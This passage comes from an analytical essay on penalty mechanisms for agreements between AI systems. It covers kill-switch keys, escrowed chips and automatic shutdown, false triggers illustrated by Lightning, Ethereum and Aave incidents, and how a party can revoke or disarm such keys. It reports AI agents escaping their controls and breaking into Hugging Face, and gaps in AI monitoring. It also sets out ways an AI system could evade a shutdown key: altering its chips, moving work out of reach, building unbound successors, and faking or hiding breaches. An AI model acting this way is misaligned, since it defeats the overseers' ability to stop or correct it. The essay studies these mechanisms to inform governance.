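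Two AI systems, A and B, could each run partly on computers that a third party controls. This host would detect a breach, decide on the penalty and cut the power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes unplugging a data centre among its methods of emergency shutdown. This would also turn off any unrelated computers in the building. Outsiders could confirm the shutdown from the building's electricity use and perhaps its heat. Cutting the power is easy, but the host has to be willing to do it. It may want to keep B as a paying tenant, or want B's chips for itself, as Baudouin had his own uses for the hostages from Riga.

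The right size for the stake is also hard to find. Patell and Guest note that a stake large enough to deter may be politically impossible, and that a sum that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country made rich by powerful AI. Suppose B would gain 10 by a breach and has staked 50. If B grows until a breach is worth 100, a stake of 50 will not deter it even if punishment is certain. Patell and Guest suggest raising the stake over time or using things that AI will not make more plentiful, such as historical treasures. AI systems may not care about treasures, so an agreement between them could instead require B to keep a fixed share of its chips with the host. The stake would then grow as B did.

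B's intentions can change as well. If the stake is too small to deter an aggressive government, rivals have to estimate how likely the present government is to become aggressive. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival attacks if that chance exceeds the loss from war divided by the loss from being at the other's mercy. If those losses are 20 and 100, the rival attacks when the chance is above 20 percent. This may be a bigger problem for AI systems than for states, because a developer can retrain a system without waiting for an election.

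### Automatic degradation

Patell and Guest's other mechanism needs no host. If credible evidence showed that the United States had launched a first strike, an automatic device would lock or destroy important American assets, such as weapons, AI systems or financial infrastructure. Their toy example is a switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centres when it detects a strike. They compare the mechanism to an escrow in which the custodian is the mechanism. The closest precedent they offer is the rule for restoring United Nations sanctions on Iran, which still left room for a vote.

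The parties can choose how long the assets stay locked and how fast the penalty fades. If B gains 10 by a breach and loses 1 for every day its computers are locked, the lock has to last more than ten days to deter the breach. B might agree more readily to a two-week lock than to the destruction of its computers. Patell and Guest note that the larger the penalty, the more certain the party facing it will want to be that nobody can fake the trigger.

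A similar lock could restrain a holder that is eager to use its key. Patell and Guest revive the active shield, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler published in 1986 for a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. A kill-switch key designed this way would work only after a breach. A could still choose not to use it, so the reluctance problem would remain, but A could no longer collect 100 by shutting down a partner that had kept the agreement.

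A would then have a reason to make the lock register a false breach, and B would have a reason to hide a real one. Patell and Guest expect that in negotiations each side would push for conditions it privately knew how to fake. They think simple conditions would be easier to agree on, such as one that disarms a weapon outside a certain area. The weapon would only have to detect its own location, while an active shield has to determine who attacked first.

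### What exists in 2026

The kill switches now in use let companies stop their own AI systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, one agent or a customer's whole account, and then block the credentials the agent needs to continue. OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents escaped their controls and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An AI monitor now alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they are supposed to pause the activity unless they find within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

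Detection seems to be a weak point. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight in all ten trials. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so the figures probably understate how well the monitoring would do against ordinary misbehaviour. But an AI system planning to break an agreement would also try to avoid being caught.

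Axios also points out that no single button can turn off a powerful AI system, because it runs on many computers. A key that stopped B in one data centre might leave it running in another and able to retaliate. A would then have less to gain from using its key first and more to fear from punishing a breach, much like a medieval hostage holder.

Chip licences that could withstand a determined attacker do not exist yet. Ansari finds that enforcement built into hardware is among the least mature of twenty proposed mechanisms. The H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters are meant for debugging and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering and another four years to get it into enough chips. Even if they started now, secure metering would not be widespread before the early 2030s.

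Deposits are the most practical of these designs today, since smart contracts already hold large sums and AI agents can use them. They work when a program can check the promise and the stake is money or another digital asset. Using computers abroad as a stake would need little new technology, but would need a willing host. Exchanged kill-switch keys, the return penalty and automatic degradation exist only as sketches.

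## False triggers

Any of these devices could impose a penalty when nobody has broken the agreement, either through an error or because somebody fed it false information. Such a penalty is called a false trigger. A human holder can also be mistaken or deceived, but he can ask the giver for an explanation before he acts, whereas a device acts on whatever its sensors report.

Suppose the counter at A's warehouse locks B's computers if fewer than a hundred crates arrive in a month. Dust on its lens might make it miss ten crates, which is an accidental error. A flood might close the road, so that the counter correctly records only eighty. If A and B would have agreed to excuse floods but did not think of them, the condition is badly specified. Somebody might also deliberately make the count too low. A could take twenty crates off the lorry before they reach the counter because it wants B's computers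 locked, and an outsider who gains from a quarrel between A and B could do the same.

A cleaner lens would prevent the miscount but not the theft. A rule excusing floods would protect B when the road really closes but also give B a reason to fake a flood.

### What an honest giver pays

The earlier condition for deterrence requires the penalty *L* to exceed *G* / (*p* − *f*), where *p* is the chance of the penalty in a given month if there is a breach and *f* is the chance if there is none.

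Suppose, for illustration, that a breach is worth 10 to the giver, and that the device fires after 90 percent of breaches and in 1 percent of honest months. To deter a breach, the penalty must exceed 10/(0.90 − 0.01), or about 11.2. A giver that never breaks the agreement still loses 1 percent of that penalty in an average month, or about 0.11.

| Chance of a false trigger per month | Smallest penalty that deters | Average monthly loss to an honest giver |
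|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 11.2 | 0.11 |
| 10 percent | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| 30 percent | 16.7 | 5 |
| 60 percent | 33.3 | 20 |

The loss grows faster than the error rate because a device that is worse at distinguishing guilt from innocence also needs a harsher penalty. A giver that values the agreement at 3 a month should refuse it once the error rate passes about 21 percent, even if the giver intends to keep every promise.

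Real penalties may also be much larger than they need to be. B might lose 1,000 if its computers were destroyed, when a penalty of 12 would be enough. If the device never made a mistake, the excess would do no harm, because B would keep its promise and the device would never impose the penalty. With a 1 percent chance of error each month, B expects to lose 10 a month. Over five years, it has a 45 percent chance of losing its computers to an error at least once.

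Return penalties make this worse, because one mistake then stops both systems. If each of two devices has a 10 percent chance of misfiring in a year, each system has a 19 percent chance of being stopped that year.

### Most penalties may be mistakes

If B breaks the agreement in one month in a thousand, there will be 100 breaches in 100,000 months, and the device will penalize 90 of them. It will also fire in 1 percent of the 99,900 months without a breach, which is 999 times. Only about 8 percent of the 1,089 penalties will be for breaches.

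A holder who knew these figures would investigate an alarm before acting on it, whereas the automatic device imposes the penalty every time. The proportion of penalties that are mistaken also rises as deterrence improves, and if B never breaks the agreement, every penalty is a mistake. A device can therefore deter very well even if its record is full of mistaken penalties, much as hostages could be good security even if none were executed.

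The risk of a false trigger also grows with the number of tests. A sensor that checks its condition every second makes about 31.5 million tests a year. To keep the yearly chance of a false trigger near 10 percent, it can give a false alarm in only about 3 tests per billion. Few sensors are that good, but the device could wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent, a device that requires two consecutive alarms can tolerate a false alarm about once in 17,000 tests, and one that requires five can tolerate one about once in 50.

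However, errors with a common cause occur together. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket exhaust. A rule requiring five reports would not have helped, because the same sunlight could produce all five.

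Petrov could not have launched Soviet missiles himself, but if he had reported an attack, his superiors would have had only minutes to decide what to do. He first doubted the alarm because of how he expected the Americans to fight a war, which no satellite measured. Kahn's imaginary machine also had a threshold of five, but it would have waited for five explosions, which cannot be confused with sunlight. A sensor that detects the harm itself is less likely to make this kind of error, but it can respond only after the harm has happened.

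### Faking a breach and hiding one

Patell and Guest point out that the kind of deception needed depends on the lock. An attacker has to hide the signs of its attack to keep an active shield locked, while a deceiver has to fake the signs of a first strike to set off automatic degradation.

When the evidence is a message, hiding a signal may be easier than faking one, because jamming a message takes less skill than forging one with a valid cryptographic signature. The reverse may be true for physical sensors. Someone who wanted to fool a seismic sensor might find it easier to create a suspicious tremor than to hide every trace of a real one.

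When the device penalizes breach, *p* falls if B can hide its breaches, and *f* rises if A or an outsider can fake them. Lowering *p* by ten percentage points weakens deterrence exactly as much as raising *f* by ten. But of the two, only faking can make an honest B lose its computers, so B should worry more about faking when it decides whether to accept the device.

How the parties write the condition can change this. If the device fires unless it receives proof of good behaviour, a deceiver can punish an innocent party just by blocking the proof, as A could by keeping B's file off the ledger. Penalties triggered by lost contact have the same weakness.

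A missing reply contributed to the deaths of two British airmen on 23 March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery shot down their Tornado as it returned from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were very general because they had to cover the many different anti-radiation missiles in use around the world.

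The Patriot crew sent an electronic query to the Tornado and got no answer, probably because the aircraft's identification equipment had failed. They could have held their fire, but they had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A badly specified condition and broken equipment were enough to cause the mistake without any deception. An enemy able to jam the reply could have caused the same result on purpose.

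### Lightning: punishing outdated records

Cryptocurrency networks have the longest public record of automatic penalties. One such network is Lightning, a payment system built on Bitcoin. Two people lock money in a channel and can then pay each other without recording every payment on the blockchain. After each payment, they both sign a new record of how much of the money each person owns. Either person can close the channel by publishing the latest record.

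One party to a payment channel might publish an older record of the balances that was more favourable to them. In an example from *Topological Analysis of Bitcoin's Lightning Network* (2019), Alice starts with 10 bitcoins in a channel with Bob and pays him 1 bitcoin three times. She now has 7, but an earlier record gives her 8. To prevent her from using it, the two exchange secrets each time they agree on a new record. If Alice publishes the old one, the money it assigns to her stays locked for a while, and Bob can use her secret to take all 10 bitcoins.

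Alice gains 1 if Bob fails to notice and loses 7 if he responds in time, so the penalty deters her if she thinks he has more than a one in eight chance of catching her. Bob's software can respond automatically if it is online before the delay runs out, but it cannot detect why Alice published the old record. She may have restored an old backup after a disk failure without knowing that it was out of date. Developers have long warned users about this, and some honest users have lost money this way, though there seems to be no count of how many.

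In *What Does It Cost to Force-Close a Lightning Channel?*, Kumar (2026) traced every forced close, in which one side closes a channel without the other's cooperation, from January 2018 to October 2026. Of about 524,000 forced closes, 950 ended in a penalty, or roughly one in 550. The penalties totalled 11.4 bitcoins. Closes that used an old record and went unpunished look like ordinary closes on the blockchain, so the figures do not measure how often cheating succeeded.

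For most of that time, a typical month had two penalties. In the week from 28 September to 5 October 2026, there were 306. The same party had funded the channels in all but one case and also collected the penalties, worth 3.18 bitcoins. Kumar found that the pattern matched a bug in Core Lightning, one of the programs people use to run channels. After the two sides changed a channel's size, the program could publish an outdated record when closing it. The developers had released a fix on 19 September, but people who had not installed it were still exposed. Another 90 closes that week followed the same pattern but happened to use the current record, so nobody was penalized.

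If Kumar is right, a single software bug caused nearly a third of Lightning penalties in almost nine years. The match is strong circumstantial evidence for this, but it isn't proof. It is also unclear whether these penalties were purely accidental. The other side of each channel closed it about half an hour after the change in size, and the blockchain does not show why, or whether the funder caused it. A funder who knew about the bug could have profited by provoking the closes, because Lightning gives the whole balance to the injured party.

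### Ethereum: punishing contradictory votes

Ethereum, another blockchain, relies on validators, which put down a deposit and vote on which transactions to accept. A validator that signs two contradictory votes, or proposes two different blocks of transactions at once, loses part of its deposit, a penalty called slashing. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) proves that a validator following the protocol will never break the voting rules by accident. But the people who run validators can make mistakes in setting them up, and the proof doesn't cover a validator that departs from the protocol as a result.

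*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counts 248 slashings up to 15 May 2023, 230 for votes and 18 for proposals. The network identified about 81 percent of the violations within ten slots, or two minutes. Rated's *Slashings*, a tracking page with entries up to March 2026, lists 573 slashed validator keys in 151 events. The exchange Kraken and the company Bitcoin Suisse account for 207 of those keys. Rated does not give causes, but large companies that earn money from running validators would have little reason to attack the network so ineffectively.

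On 10 September 2025, the network slashed 39 validators belonging to the company Ankr. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) explains that Ankr had accidentally run a second copy of them during maintenance, so both copies were signing votes with the same keys. SSV Labs makes software that splits a validator's work among several operators, and had an interest in showing that its product was not at fault, but EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also blames operator error. The network had slashed another validator about an hour and a half earlier, and SSV Labs could not find out why. At least 39 of that day's 40 slashings were therefore mistakes.

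That sample is too small to give a rate for slashing as a whole. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* claims that most slashings are unintentional and happen when two programs use the same key. Consensys gives no count, and it sells a service that promises to avoid such slashings. Still, the claim fits the Ankr case and the names at the top of Rated's list.

In the Ankr case, the network correctly detected two contradictory signatures. Such signatures are almost perfect evidence that somebody used a key twice, but poor evidence that anyone meant to attack the network. Ethereum penalizes double signing as a proxy for an intention to attack, which it cannot prove. Ankr broke the agreement if it was simply never to sign twice, but if the agreement was not to attack the network, the penalty was a false trigger.

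AI systems might make this mistake more easily than companies. B may run as many copies of itself, and a copy that an engineer restarts from stored data could repeat or contradict something another copy has already signed. Anyone who stole B's signing key could also frame B by signing a contradictory message. Patell and Guest mention this kind of false trigger, where the cryptographic evidence is valid but misleading.

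Ethereum increases the fine when many validators offend at about the same time, because that could be a coordinated attack. A bug in widely used software would also make many validators offend at once. Most penalties have cost around 1 ether, according to Consensys, but in an extreme case a validator could lose its entire deposit.

### Liquidations at the wrong price

In a lending program on a blockchain, a borrower puts up digital assets as collateral. If the collateral falls too far in value, the program allows liquidation, in which anyone can repay part of the debt and take some of the collateral at a discount. Liquidation is meant to protect lenders, not to punish borrowers, but it works like a self-executing penalty. The program gets prices from an outside source called an oracle, so a wrong price can trigger liquidation and cost a borrower money even if the market has not moved.

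*Signals and Spoils* (2026) describes how Aave, a large lending program, determines when a loan is eligible for liquidation. Aave multiplies the value of the collateral by a fixed percentage and divides by the debt, and the loan becomes eligible when this ratio falls below 1. If the collateral is worth 100, the percentage is 95 and the debt is 93, the ratio is 1.02 and the loan is safe. But if the oracle reports a price that is 2.85 percent too low, the ratio drops to 0.99 and the borrower can lose collateral.

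Aave made an error of that size on 10 March 2026 with wstETH, a token whose value in ether rises gradually. To stop attackers from inflating the token's price and borrowing against it, Aave capped how fast the exchange rate could rise. According to *Post-Mortem*, the incident report on Aave's forum, an automated agent tried to update the cap's starting point to 1.2282, the exchange rate from seven days before. Another safety rule allowed the starting point to rise by only 3 percent every three days, so the program recorded 1.1919 instead, but with the date from seven days before. From this mismatched rate and date, it calculated that the exchange rate could be no higher than about 1.194, well below the true rate, and used that limit to price the collateral.

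The mistake led to about $26 million of liquidations in 34 accounts. The liquidators made about 499 ether, much of it because they could buy the collateral too cheaply. Aave recovered part of this and planned to compensate the borrowers from its treasury. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), a separate assessment by a group that reviews risks for Aave, notes that this was the agent's first update and that simulating it beforehand would have revealed the problem. The agent's operator accepted responsibility in Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* and pointed out that its systems had carried out thousands of earlier updates without incident. Even with such a low failure rate, one bad update harmed many borrowers at once.

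All the liquidations in this incident resulted from an error, but there is no comparable figure for liquidations in general. Such errors also occur in other programs. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that Moonwell, a smaller lending program, valued a token at just over a dollar when its market price was about $2,200. People and bots rushed to profit from the mistake, leaving Moonwell with $1.78 million of debts that nobody would repay. Moonwell had already lost almost $3.7 million through a different pricing error in November 2025. At Moonwell, the error hurt the lending side as well as borrowers, so a holder also has reason to fear a faulty trigger.

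During a market crash on 10 October 2025, three assets briefly traded on the exchange Binance far below their intended values. Binance paid about $283 million to affected users, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reports that Binance acknowledged "technical issues" and then promised another $300 million to users who had been forcibly liquidated. The payments do not show how many liquidations were mistaken, since prices were also falling elsewhere.

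Aave and Binance could correct some of the harm because the losses were financial and somebody was willing to pay. An AI system that loses its computers to a false trigger may have nobody to compensate it, and compensation may be impossible if the penalty destroys the system.

### Better sensors and better deception

Most of the known errors look preventable. Somebody could have simulated the Aave update, installed the Core Lightning fix or checked for a second copy of Ankr's validators. More capable AI systems might do these things routinely and build better sensors. False triggers could therefore become rare by the time AI systems need such agreements.

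Combining sensors can greatly reduce honest errors. Suppose each sensor catches 90 percent of breaches and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of months without a breach, and that the sensors' errors are independent.

| The device fires if | Breaches punished | False triggers in honest months | Sensors a guilty party must fool to hide a breach | Sensors a deceiver must fool to fake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
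| Its only sensor raises an alarm | 90 percent | 1 percent | One | One |
| Both of two sensors do | 81 percent | 0.01 percent | One | Two |
| Either of two sensors does | 99 percent | 2 percent | Two | One |
| At least two of three sensors do | 97 percent | 0.03 percent | Two | Two |

If the device requires two sensors to agree, false triggers become a hundred times rarer and the necessary penalty rises only from 11.2 to about 12.3. But a guilty party then needs to fool only one of the two sensors to hide a breach. If either sensor alone can trigger the penalty, a breach is harder to hide but easier to fake. Requiring two of three sensors to agree is better than using a single sensor in all these respects, as long as no single trick works on two of them.

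Better sensors do not have the same effect on deception, because a deceiver adapts to them, unlike dust and sunlight. An AI system that has agreed to a sensor can buy another like it and practise fooling it in private. The sensor's record of honest errors does not show how often such attempts will succeed. Suppose that, after both sides have studied the improved device, it fires in only 40 percent of months with a breach and in 5 percent of honest months. The penalty then has to exceed 28.6, and an honest giver loses about 1.4 a month, nearly thirteen times what it lost with the original sensor when nobody was trying to fool the device.

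Defences against deception can also cause errors. Aave used a cap to stop attackers from manipulating a price, and a limit on sudden changes as a further precaution. Together, these two safeguards produced a false price without any attacker's involvement.

The deceiver does not always have the advantage. Cryptographic signatures are easy to check and extremely hard to forge, so Bob cannot invent an old record that Alice never signed. He would have to steal her keys or get her software to publish a real one. Lightning also provides some evidence that people hide signals less often than they could. In one attack, the attacker keeps replacing a victim's transaction before the network can record it, until the victim misses a deadline and loses a payment. Kumar found no loss since 2021 with the pattern that this attack leaves, except in a test that an operator ran against its own nodes. Nodes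 that forward payments lost 38 payments in that period, but probably because the nodes were offline or failed to act.

However, the 38 payments were worth 0.44 bitcoins in total, and an AI system that could disable a rival by faking one breach would have far more reason to try. It might also be far more capable than the people who attack payment channels. The agreement depends on how well each side can deceive the sensors. If AI systems differ in ability as much as Leskelä expects, B may be unable to put a reliable upper limit on *f*, because it does not know what a more capable A can fake. B could still accept a penalty tied to its own signatures, if it can protect its keys, or a penalty small enough to survive. But it would have good reason to refuse a device that could destroy it based on a sensor that A understands better.

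## Key revocation and other ways to disarm a penalty

If system B gives system A a kill-switch key, B still has the chips, the software and the building they are in. The key works only as long as B's chips respond to it, and B could change them so that they don't. Llywelyn had no such option when King John held his son Gruffydd, because nothing he did in Gwynedd could make it harder for John to hang Gruffydd.

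Revocation means making a key or trigger ineffective after handing it over. It is a problem because the lock usually belongs to the party it is supposed to restrain. Patell and Guest take the locks that states put on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized firing as evidence that credible locks are feasible, but they note that these locks restrain individuals and not the military as a whole. A's key, by contrast, has to work against B as a whole.

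### Ways to disarm a penalty

B could alter the chips that the key controls so that they ignore A's messages, or move its important work to chips that the key does not reach. It could also build a successor that has the same goals but falls outside the agreement. If B's stake is in escrow, B could try to take it back.

Changing the lock or emptying the escrow lowers *c*, the chance that the punishment is carried out. Moving work or building a successor lowers *L*, because A can still stop the old system but B loses less. Suppose B gains 10 from a breach, would lose 50 if A used the key, and is certain to be punished. A breach benefits B once it has moved more than 40 of the 50 out of A's reach.

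Medieval hostage givers had roughly equivalent ways to disarm a penalty. Hostages escaped, as the French prince Louis of Anjou did in 1363 while held as security for his father's ransom. Givers also substituted someone they valued less, as a man of Anjou did when he sent King John of England a nephew instead of a son. A hostage's worth could also fall during custody. Llywelyn of Gwynedd gave John his son Gruffydd but later made a younger son, Dafydd, his heir. If John had still been holding Gruffydd then, he would have had less leverage over Gwynedd.

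Edward III of England could hardly have missed that Louis was gone, and Louis's father went back to captivity in London, where he died. A may get no warning that its key can no longer be used to penalize B. A key that has stopped working looks the same as one that works, and a key may still work after B has stopped needing the system it controls.

### Successors that the key does not cover

Patell and Guest describe automatic degradation, a device that would lock American assets after a first strike. They note that even if the device covered every existing AI system, the United States could train successors without it, though the money this would cost is some deterrent. If a breach is worth 10 to B and a successor costs 12, B will not build one just to escape the penalty.

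But B may want a successor anyway. Developers often replace their AI systems, and if B was going to build a better version of itself for ordinary reasons, it gives up nothing extra to escape the penalty. The key can lose its value as a guarantee without anyone intending it, much as Gruffydd's value would have fallen as Dafydd grew up.

One remedy is to make each system refuse to help build its successor unless the successor carries the same guarantee. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse particular requests reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. Preserving a refusal across many generations would presumably be harder still. The remedy could also be dangerous, because people may need to change a system's goals to prevent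 accidents, and the same technique could make a badly chosen principle permanent.

Their other suggestion, which they call much more speculative, is to extend the trigger so that the United States' existing assets would also lock if it were caught building AI systems without the device. This works only if somebody can find the new systems. Patell and Guest say that ruling out secret ones might require tracking large amounts of computing power within the country, which B might be no more willing to allow than a government would.

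The trigger would also need a definition of a successor. It is unclear whether B has built one if it retrains part of itself or writes a program to run its warehouse. A narrow definition could let B build what is in effect a successor without triggering the penalty, while a broad one would penalize an honest B for routine work.

### Theft from escrow

A party strong enough to break an agreement may also be strong enough to take back the assets it placed in escrow. Patell and Guest worry that an aggressive United States could use the same military capabilities against both its rivals and the country holding its assets. They suggest that the custodian might be able to destroy the assets as soon as it notices a violation. The United States would then have to strike the rival and the custodian at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

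Suppose B has an 80 percent chance of overpowering A and an 80 percent chance of overpowering the custodian. If the custodian waits, B can overpower A first and then attack the custodian with all its forces, repeatedly if necessary. If the custodian reacts immediately, B has to overpower both at once. Its chance of doing so is 64 percent if the two outcomes are independent, and lower if it has to divide its forces. Patell and Guest call immediate reaction only a partial mitigation, and the example supports them, since B still succeeds more often than not.

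The custodian also has to notice the violation, decide to act and destroy the assets before B reaches them. If it stops to ask B for an explanation, B may get there first, so it has to act on the first reports, when it is least sure they are true. It may also be reluctant to lose B as a tenant.

### What a holder can check

A can use a challenge-and-response test to check whether B's chips still accept A's key. A signs a random number with the key and sends it to a chip, which checks the signature and returns a reply that only that chip can produce. A uses a new number each time, so B cannot reuse an old reply. A valid reply shows that the chip accepts the key at that moment.

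It does not show that the chip would stop on A's command, or that stopping the chip would stop B, which may have copied its weights to machines A doesn't know about. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), drawing on work by Kolt, notes that stopping an AI agent may require intervening on each of its sub-agents, the other AI systems that work for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that switching off the original system may not stop a process that other people and systems have already acted on.

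A would learn more by using the key. Suppose the agreement lets A run drills that stop a random sample of B's chips for a minute without warning. If B has disabled the lock on a fifth of its chips, a drill on 20 of them has a 99 percent chance of including at least one that keeps running. If B has disabled the lock on only 1 percent, the chance is 18 percent. A needs its own evidence that the chips stopped, since B could lie. The drill also has to look like a real shutdown until it ends, or B could obey only the drills. Even repeated drills test only the chips A knows about.

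A test attack by a skilled outsider could reveal other weaknesses. According to Axios, the research nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Even after such a test, a safeguard may still have faults that the attackers missed.

### What secure hardware adds

Some chips support attestation. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes it, the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and a remote party can trace the signature to the manufacturer. A could use attestation to confirm that B's chips had started with the agreed lock in place.

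A then has to trust the manufacturer and the hardware. *PAL*M* (2026), which extends attestation to properties of large AI models, assumes that Nvidia's H100 chips are trustworthy and leaves physical attacks out of scope. But B owns its machines and can open them. Researchers demonstrated practical physical attacks in 2025, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that they require direct access to the machine, so a closely guarded data centre resists them better. This is one reason to house B's chips with a third party even if A holds the key.

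*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes several kinds of protection. Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some, but not all, relevant attackers. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector quickly see that an attack has happened, but doesn't prevent it. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys when someone opens the case.

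*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the American think tank CNAS, suggests that tamper-evident chips could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. But the inspector has to arrive in time. The risk that A will find a broken seal deters B while B wants the agreement to continue. Once B is about to break the agreement openly, it has no reason to care whether A finds the seal broken a month later.

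A chip that deletes its keys when it detects tampering can impose the penalty without an inspector, but it can also delete them by mistake. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that even a low rate of false alerts could cause trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips. If each of 10,000 chips gave one false alert every ten years, B would lose almost three chips a day.

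CNAS also cautions that commercial versions of these security features were typically not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Some designs try to fix this by changing the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed putting a licence check in firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, and estimated that some existing chips could support it within a year. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* argues that a sophisticated physical attack might defeat such a lock at a single point, and that Petrie's many security blocks would make such an attack much harder.

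### Commands and permissions

A key can either send a command that stops B or issue a permission that B must renew to keep running. The difference matters most when B tries to disarm the key.

A shutdown command works only if it reaches the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* rejects sending chips an "off" signal because there is no reliable way to reach chips that are in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The chips it proposes instead run on licences that expire, and their allowance of computation starts at zero each time they power on.

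With such a chip, B gains nothing by revoking A's key, because a chip that rejects A's messages also rejects A's licences. Hiding a chip doesn't help, since it needs a new licence as soon as B switches it on again. To escape the penalty, B would have to defeat the lock or use chips that never had one.

Renewable permissions also make punishment easier for A, which only has to let them expire, much as a medieval holder could punish by keeping a hostage for a few more years. They protect A from attack too, because if B destroyed A, nobody would renew B's permissions, and B would soon stop running unless it had stolen the key that signs them.

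But B now depends on A's survival and on the connection between them. If A lost every copy of the signing key in a fire, B's chips would stop for good. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup is another copy that B could steal. If a storm cuts the connection, B stops even if it has kept the agreement. An outsider could also stop B by jamming the signal, and A could deliberately withhold a licence and claim that a storm had cut the connection.

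*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests licences that last for days, which leaves time to restore the connection, use a satellite or carry the licence to the chips on a storage device. But B can then keep running for those days after a breach.

Closing off revocation can increase the number of false triggers. For example, suppose a breach is worth 10 to B. A decides to punish 90 percent of breaches, and wrongly decides to punish B in 1 percent of honest months. The connection fails for more than a day in 20 percent of months and for more than a week in 4 percent. If A relies on a command to impose the penalty, B can sometimes block it. The smallest penalty that deters a breach is again *G* / (*p* − *f*).

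| Arrangement | Breaches punished (*p*) | Honest months punished (*f*) | Smallest penalty that deters | Average monthly loss to an honest B at that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command that B can block half the time | 45 percent | 1 percent | 22.7 | 0.23 |
| Command that B can block nine times in ten | 9 percent | 1 percent | 125 | 1.25 |
| Permission that lasts a week | 90 percent | 5 percent | 11.8 | 0.59 |
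| Permission that lasts a day | 90 percent | 21 percent | 14.5 | 3.0 |

Replacing the command with a week-long permission makes false triggers five times as common. With these numbers, the two arrangements leave an honest B equally well off if B could block the command 80 percent of the time. If B could block it only half the time, an honest B is worse off with the permission, even though the penalty can be smaller. At 90 percent, an honest B is better off with the permission, because a command that B can usually block needs a very large penalty to deter cheating.

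The parties may not be able to choose the size of the penalty, however. If B loses 50 whenever it is stopped, an honest B loses 0.5 a month on average under the command and 2.5 under the week-long permission. If B can block the command half the time, that loss is still enough to deter a breach, so the permission would only add mistakes. A would need the permission despite the mistakes if B could block the command nine times in ten, because the command would then not deter a breach.

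A day-long permission is the worst choice for an honest B unless B could do serious damage or escape if it kept running for a few days after a breach. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* leaves open how much use each licence should allow, and notes that renewing licences more often has both benefits and drawbacks.

### Disarming before the breach

A giver who plans to break an agreement has good reason to disarm the penalty first. Suppose the agreement says only that B must deliver half the factory's output. In March, B moves its important work to new chips that A's key doesn't work on, and in April it stops delivering. The move isn't a breach, so A has no grounds to use the key in March, and by April the key can no longer disrupt B's important work. To prevent this, the agreement has to count disarming the penalty as a breach, and A has to discover it while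 the penalty can still hurt B.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a model for such a rule. This draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. A country could therefore violate it by working on a way to hide AI training, even if it never trained a forbidden system. The proposal relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to look for such research, and A might not be able to count on either inside B.

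A's chance of catching B depends on how long the disarming takes. If A has a 20 percent chance each week of discovering a secret successor, and B needs ten weeks to build one, A has about an 89 percent chance of finding out before B finishes. If B needs only one week, A's chance is 20 percent. Inspections are most useful against slow methods, such as building new systems or data centres. B might change a lock in seconds, so A needs secure hardware or renewable permissions to guard against that.

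Discovery also puts A under pressure. A holder with a secure hostage can wait, investigate and negotiate, but one whose key may stop working next week has to use it soon or risk losing the chance. A holder that was reluctant to use the key may then use it hastily, while the evidence is still incomplete.

Much of that evidence will be ambiguous, because honest systems also replace their hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* assumes that AI chips last around three years, so B might retire a third of its chips in an ordinary year. This turnover can help A by providing chances to fix weaknesses in the lock, but it also gives B an excuse to move its work. An agreement that treats every replacement as disarming will penalize routine maintenance, but B will describe its escape as maintenance if that is exempt. A and B could agree that B must put locks on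 its new chips, and let A test them, before it moves any work off the old ones. An honest B could comply with some delay, and A could watch for work being moved before the test, although it would still see only the chips that B had declared.

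## Delays, vetoes and graded penalties

An override is a power to stop or delay a penalty once its trigger has fired. If dust makes the counter at A's warehouse miss ten crates, someone with an override can check the warehouse before B loses its computers. But the same person could also excuse B when it is guilty, and automation was supposed to remove that discretion.

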